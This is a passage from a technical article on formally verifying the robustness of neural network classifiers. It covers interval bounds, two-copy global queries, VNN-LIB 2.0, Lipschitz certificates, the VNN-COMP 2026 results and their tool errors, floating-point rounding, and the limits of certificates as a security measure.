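In the small network, SR is easier to prove than CR on the same ball. The simplest proof method, interval analysis, computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron in turn. For x′ between −1 and 1, h₁ is 0 and h₂ lies between 0 and 3, so f₀ is between 1 and 4 and f₁ is between 2 and 5. These ranges prove SR with δ = 2, but they don't prove CR because they overlap. To prove CR, the verifier must take into account that both scores rise and fall with the same h₂.

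A network is also harder to verify when fewer of its neurons are stable. A stable neuron's input stays on one side of zero throughout the ball, so it requires no guess. At radius 1, the first neuron is stable and the second is not. One benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues uses a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network to compute the same function with fewer stable neurons, making it harder to verify but equally robust.

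Whether a verifier finishes in time also depends on the radius and how the network was trained. The organisers' report includes tests of α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, on six networks trained to be easy to certify. Each test covered 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images for the wider of two networks at radius 2/255, but on 1.3% for a network of the same design at 8/255. Both tests used CR under L∞.

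### Global properties and two copies of the network

In a local query for SR, x is fixed, so f(x) is a known number. In a global query, both x and x′ vary, so the verifier needs a copy of the network for each. It searches for a pair at most ε apart whose scores differ by more than δ. For the small network with ε = 0.1, the local property at 0 holds with δ = 0.2, but the global property requires δ = 0.4 because f₀ has slope 4 for x > 1.

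If a tool does not accept constraints that link two inputs, the combined network can instead take x and r as inputs, with r limited to between −ε and ε, and feed x + r to the second copy. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* uses this idea in a proof.

The first version of VNN-LIB allowed only one network per query, so people merged copies of a network into a single file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that a verifier then cannot reuse results about one copy for the other, and that the merged file is not the one that will run in the product. Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks and state that one is equal to another. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, had already developed a compiler to the older format for specifications that apply the same network several times.

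Two copies of a network have twice as many neurons, but the larger input region is probably the greater difficulty. Few neurons stay on one side of zero across the entire input space, so a verifier has to split the problem into many more cases. The competition's benchmarks reflect this difficulty. Those that relate two networks are based on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs per network, whereas the local benchmarks include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Another benchmark requires safety properties to hold at every state of a controlled system, but its systems have only two to six dimensions.

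### Certificates from a Lipschitz bound

The margin argument proves CR without any search. If the difference between the top score and any other score changes at a rate of at most K, no perturbation smaller than margin/K can change the predicted class.

Brau and colleagues distinguish such certificates from verification. A verifier takes a given radius and tries to prove that the network is robust within it. A certificate is itself a radius, and computing it takes only one forward pass through the network if the bound is known. A complete verifier can also find a radius by repeatedly halving a range of possible values. For the small network, 11 queries starting from the range 0 to 2 would locate the true radius to within 0.001.

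The certificate is only as good as the bound. At x = 0 the margin is 1, and four ways of bounding the slope give very different results:

| Bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Product of the bounds for each layer, L = 2 × 3 = 6 | 1/12 |
| Exact Lipschitz constant of the scores, L = 4 | 1/8 |
| Exact bound on the difference between the scores, K = 3 | 1/3 |
| Bound on the difference within radius 1 only, K = 0 | 1 |
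| True robust radius | 4/3 |

The first two rows use margin/(2L). At a radius of 0.5, CR holds, but none of the first three certificates proves it. The difference between the scores is constant until x′ reaches 1, but a global bound has to allow for the steep part beyond. A local bound avoids this but requires a separate calculation for each input.

Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed to remove the gap between the certificate and the true radius. Their score equals the distance to the decision boundary, so its slope is exactly 1 wherever the certificate depends on it. For the small network, that score would be 4/3 − x. Ordinary training does not produce a score with this property.

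### Proved, attacked and sampled robustness

A statement such as "70% of the test images are robust" can come from a verifier, an attack or random sampling. Casadio and colleagues define a measure for each:

- Constraint satisfaction is the share of inputs for which the property holds throughout the ball.
- Constraint security is the share for which a given attack finds no violation.
- Constraint accuracy is the share of random perturbations that satisfy the property, averaged over the inputs.

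Only constraint satisfaction is the share of robust inputs. A verifier with limited time may not settle every input, so the share it proves robust is a lower bound. Constraint security is an upper bound on the share of robust inputs, because an attack can miss a violation but cannot find one where none exists. Constraint accuracy is also an upper bound, apart from sampling error in the choice of inputs, because a robust input passes on every perturbation. However, it can be close to 100% even if no input is robust.

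Neither upper bound is always tighter than the other. In the small network at a radius of 1.4, the failures lie between 4/3 and 1.4. A random perturbation falls in that range 2.4% of the time, so a few hundred samples would almost certainly find a failure. But an attack that starts at 0 and follows the gradient of the loss never moves, because the difference between the scores is flat there. Under constraint security with this attack, the input would count as robust.

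The tests of α,β-CROWN on networks trained for certification show how wide the range can be. The last column is based on the assumption that the verifier found a counterexample for every correctly classified image that it neither proved robust nor left undecided.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Proved robust | Undecided | True share lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% and 72.6% |
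| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% and 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5% and 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6% and 35.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8% and 30.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4% and 32.4% |

Certified accuracy depends partly on how easy a network is to verify. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but the wide network may be more robust. On Tiny-ImageNet, the wide network has the higher certified accuracy, but the standard network may be more robust.

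### What verifiers solved in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 additional benchmarks. In 2026 there were 13 tools, with 24 regular benchmarks and 6 additional ones. The regular benchmarks contained 3,373 queries:

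| Tool | Queries solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a standard attack and then a fast, incomplete proof method. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the advanced methods mainly help with proving robustness. (Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.)

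Teams propose the benchmarks themselves and choose sizes and time limits that make them neither trivial nor hopeless, so the winner's 94% success rate does not mean that verifiers can handle 94% of practical questions. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a basic method could already verify. Another benchmark uses vision transformers with only two or three layers and a perturbation radius of 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

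Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such results, partly because of a late bug. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one. SobolBox reports that a property holds when an extensive search finds no violation, a method labelled unsound in the tool's own description. When one tool reports that it has proved a property and no other tool finds a counterexample, the organisers usually cannot tell whether that result is correct.

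Two benchmarks address this problem. One contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. The other turns 100 3-SAT formulas with known answers into ReLU networks, much as in the hardness proof. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to require tools to supply a proof that others can check.

### What the query language can express

VNN-LIB 2.0 can express most of the worst-case definitions. Its constraints can add, subtract and multiply any inputs and outputs, so they can express LR and Euclidean balls directly, although a given tool may not support them. Queries can also refer to neurons inside the network. The language has no exponential function, so a softmax has to be part of the network rather than the query.

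The constraints contain no quantifiers, so the two versions of relaxed top-K robustness need different numbers of queries. The version in which one k must work for the whole ball takes up to K queries, one for each k, and holds if any of them has no counterexample. The weaker formula that Leino and Fredrikson printed needs only one query, which looks for an x′ at which every k fails. The weaker version is therefore more convenient to check, but a user who wants a stable set of labels has to avoid choosing it for that reason.

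### Proofs over real numbers and networks that round

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart. If a network computes the score for one class as 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right, the result is 0, but subtracting before adding 1 gives the exact value, 1. If the other class scores 0.5, a proof over the real numbers would correctly show that the first class wins in the mathematical function, but a program that computes from left to right would predict the other class.

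Such large numbers are rare in practice, but small rounding errors matter whenever two scores are almost equal, and a verifier searches for such inputs. Roy and colleagues criticise the first version of VNN-LIB because it gave users no way to specify which kind of number they meant. In version 2.0 each input and output has a declared type, and the paper also defines a version of the language for real numbers. Users can now specify the kind of number, but ONNX, the file format that the competition uses for networks, still has no formal semantics, so the file alone may not determine how a device will round.

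The problem also affects counterexamples. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers would count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool receives full points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because a borderline input may still be a counterexample on one computer and not on another.

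One remedy is to prove more than the definition requires. If rounding can change the difference between two scores by at most τ, a proof that the true class leads by more than τ throughout the ball also guarantees that the deployed program predicts that class. This requires a reliable τ for the actual hardware, and the verifier must also account for its own rounding. PyRAT's developers claim that it does so on CPUs, but they do not extend the claim to GPUs, which verifiers use for large networks.

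### Whether a certificate provides security

The case for certificates rests largely on the poor record of defences tested only against known attacks. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which researchers propose a defence and show that it stops the known attacks, but stronger or better-tuned attacks then weaken it. Later attacks cannot weaken a valid certificate, because no counterexample exists inside the certified ball.

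But an attacker can move the input outside the ball. Suppose someone moves the input of the small network from 0 to 3. The scores become 12 and 7, so the network now predicts class 0. With the bound K = 3, the user receives this wrong answer with a certified radius of 5/3, five times the radius of 1/3 at the original input. The certificate is true, and it rules out that the input was moved from a point less than 5/3 away that the network assigns to class 1, but it does not rule out a larger move.

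Forcing the attacker to make a change of 3 helps the defender if such a change would be obvious or hard to make. For malicious PDFs, the files an attacker can produce do not form a ball, so the defender would need a different perturbation set, and verifiers handle such sets less well than boxes.

Time is also a constraint, because protecting a classifier during operation requires a certificate for each new input. A verifier that may need 1,000 seconds per image is too slow for a moving car. Lipschitz certificates are fast enough, but they require a specially trained network. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier but has to run it many times per input.
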